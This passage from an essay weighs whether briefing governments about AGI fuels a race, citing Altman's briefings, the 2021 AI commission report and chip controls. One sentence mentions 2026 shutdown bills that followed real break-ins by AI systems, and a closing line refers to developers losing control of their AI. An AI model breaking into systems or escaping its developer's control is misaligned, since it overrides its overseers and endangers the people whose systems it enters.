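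In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus makes the broader accusation that people who warned of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the companies' models were vital to national survival. He suggests that this may partly explain why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was so aggressive in his dispute with Anthropic. But Marcus offers no evidence that Hegseth acted because of such warnings, and the limits Anthropic set on its models are reason enough for a dispute.

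People worried about AI risk are not solely to blame for the race narrative, because companies had used it earlier for their own ends. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began with China's 2017 AI plan. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. People worried about AI risk probably had more to do with the later ideas that AGI was near and that the first country to build it would dominate permanently.

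### Has any text or briefing changed policy?

The clearest failure was one of the earliest briefings. In 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), which summarizes the same report, states that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. One official decided that it was a sales pitch. Hearing that a rival was racing to AGI was not enough to persuade officials, at least when the messenger wanted money and the agencies could check the claim.

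The strongest candidate for a success is the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt. It called for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022. Several people who worked on the controls had ties to the commission or to CSET, and one of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. According to Transformer, concern about AGI was part of the motive for the controls.

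This makes it plausible that ideas about AGI influenced policy before ChatGPT. It does not show that the report persuaded anyone, since officials who already wanted controls may have helped to write it or used it as support. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, much less than a fivefold increase. Chip controls deny inputs to a rival, so even a clear link between ideas about AGI and the controls would not show that awareness led the government to speed up AGI development.

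The influence of Aschenbrenner's essay is harder to assess. *America's Superintelligence Project* says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that the essay brought the idea into the mainstream. The Commission made its recommendation five months after he published it. But Kuiken told Axios that he had put the idea to his fellow commissioners, arguing that they should assume China might surprise them at any time. Other people were making similar arguments. A week before the recommendation, OpenAI's chief lobbyist warned in Washington of a "compute gap", as Obsolete reports. Congress did not create the programme that the Commission recommended.

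Altman tried again in January 2025, when he told President-elect Donald Trump in a 25-minute call that the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's term (The Japan Times, 2025). Days later Trump stood beside him to announce the Stargate data centres. Altman was already preparing that announcement when he made the call, and the project was privately funded. He had also appealed to Trump's love of a big deal, so the forecast may have mattered less to Trump than the size of the $500 billion investment.

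No text or briefing has clearly led a government to fund AGI development. It is no easier to prove that warnings about danger influenced governments, since the shutdown bills of 2026 followed real break-ins by AI systems, which may have prompted the bills on their own.

### The case for telling and the case against

The best argument for informing governments is that only they can negotiate a treaty, inspect a foreign data centre or force every company to obey the same limit. They could also keep the number of AGI projects small, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Fewer projects would leave fewer chances for a careless developer to cause a disaster.

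Governments will probably grasp AGI's strategic importance anyway, and a late discovery could be worse than an early one. A president who first took AGI seriously after learning that a rival was months from building it would have no inspectors, no agreed warning signs and little time to check whether the news was true. A verification system takes years to prepare, so somebody has to tell governments about AGI before they feel a need for verification.

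On the other hand, a government that learns early could start spending on AGI years before it would otherwise have noticed, and frighten its rivals into doing the same. Nobody can take the information back if the response is bad. Even the advice to stay silent was tentative. *AGI Timelines in Governance*, which compares strategies for an early and a later arrival of AGI, recommends not publicising AGI's risks but attaches a figure of only 60% to that advice.

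Whether telling a government about AGI makes a race less likely depends on how much it would understand and what it would do if it found out later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government has an 80% chance of racing if it understands only that AGI is powerful, a 50% chance if it also understands that AGI could harm its builder, and a 70% chance if nobody tells it and it finds out later. Telling it then makes a race less likely only if the chance that it understands both points is more than one in three. If the chance of racing after finding out later were 55% instead, the chance that it understands both points would have to be more than five in six.

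Telling only one government may also not be enough. If the situation is a stag hunt, Washington must believe that Beijing understands the danger too. A shared warning from scientists in both countries to both governments avoids some of this difficulty.

### How much is left to decide?

Some people who had opposed talking to governments about AGI changed their minds after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They had feared that government interest would bring more money into the field and shorten the time before AGI, but competition between companies brought the money in anyway. The same reasoning is stronger in late 2026, because the United States and China both treat AI as strategic and campaigners already warn legislators directly. Connor Leahy, for example, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he considered superintelligence the most acute risk, according to testimony published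 by openparliament.ca.

If cautious people stayed silent now, the companies that hope to build AGI would still tell officials that it is powerful, but officials would hear less about the danger. This is a strong reason for cautious people to speak, though not to repeat the companies' message. A safety researcher who spends most of a briefing on how quickly AI is improving, and leaves the problem of controlling it to the last few minutes, may make the official more inclined to race.

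Some information could still be hazardous. Governments that treat AI as strategic do not necessarily believe that AGI is close, and Trump's AI advisers have publicly rejected the idea that it is. The most hazardous would be an AGI equivalent of the MAUD report, a convincing plan for building AGI that a state could carry out faster than the companies. Anyone who had such a plan would have good reason to consult others before publishing it, but much less reason to keep quiet about how inspections might work or how a developer could lose control of its AI.
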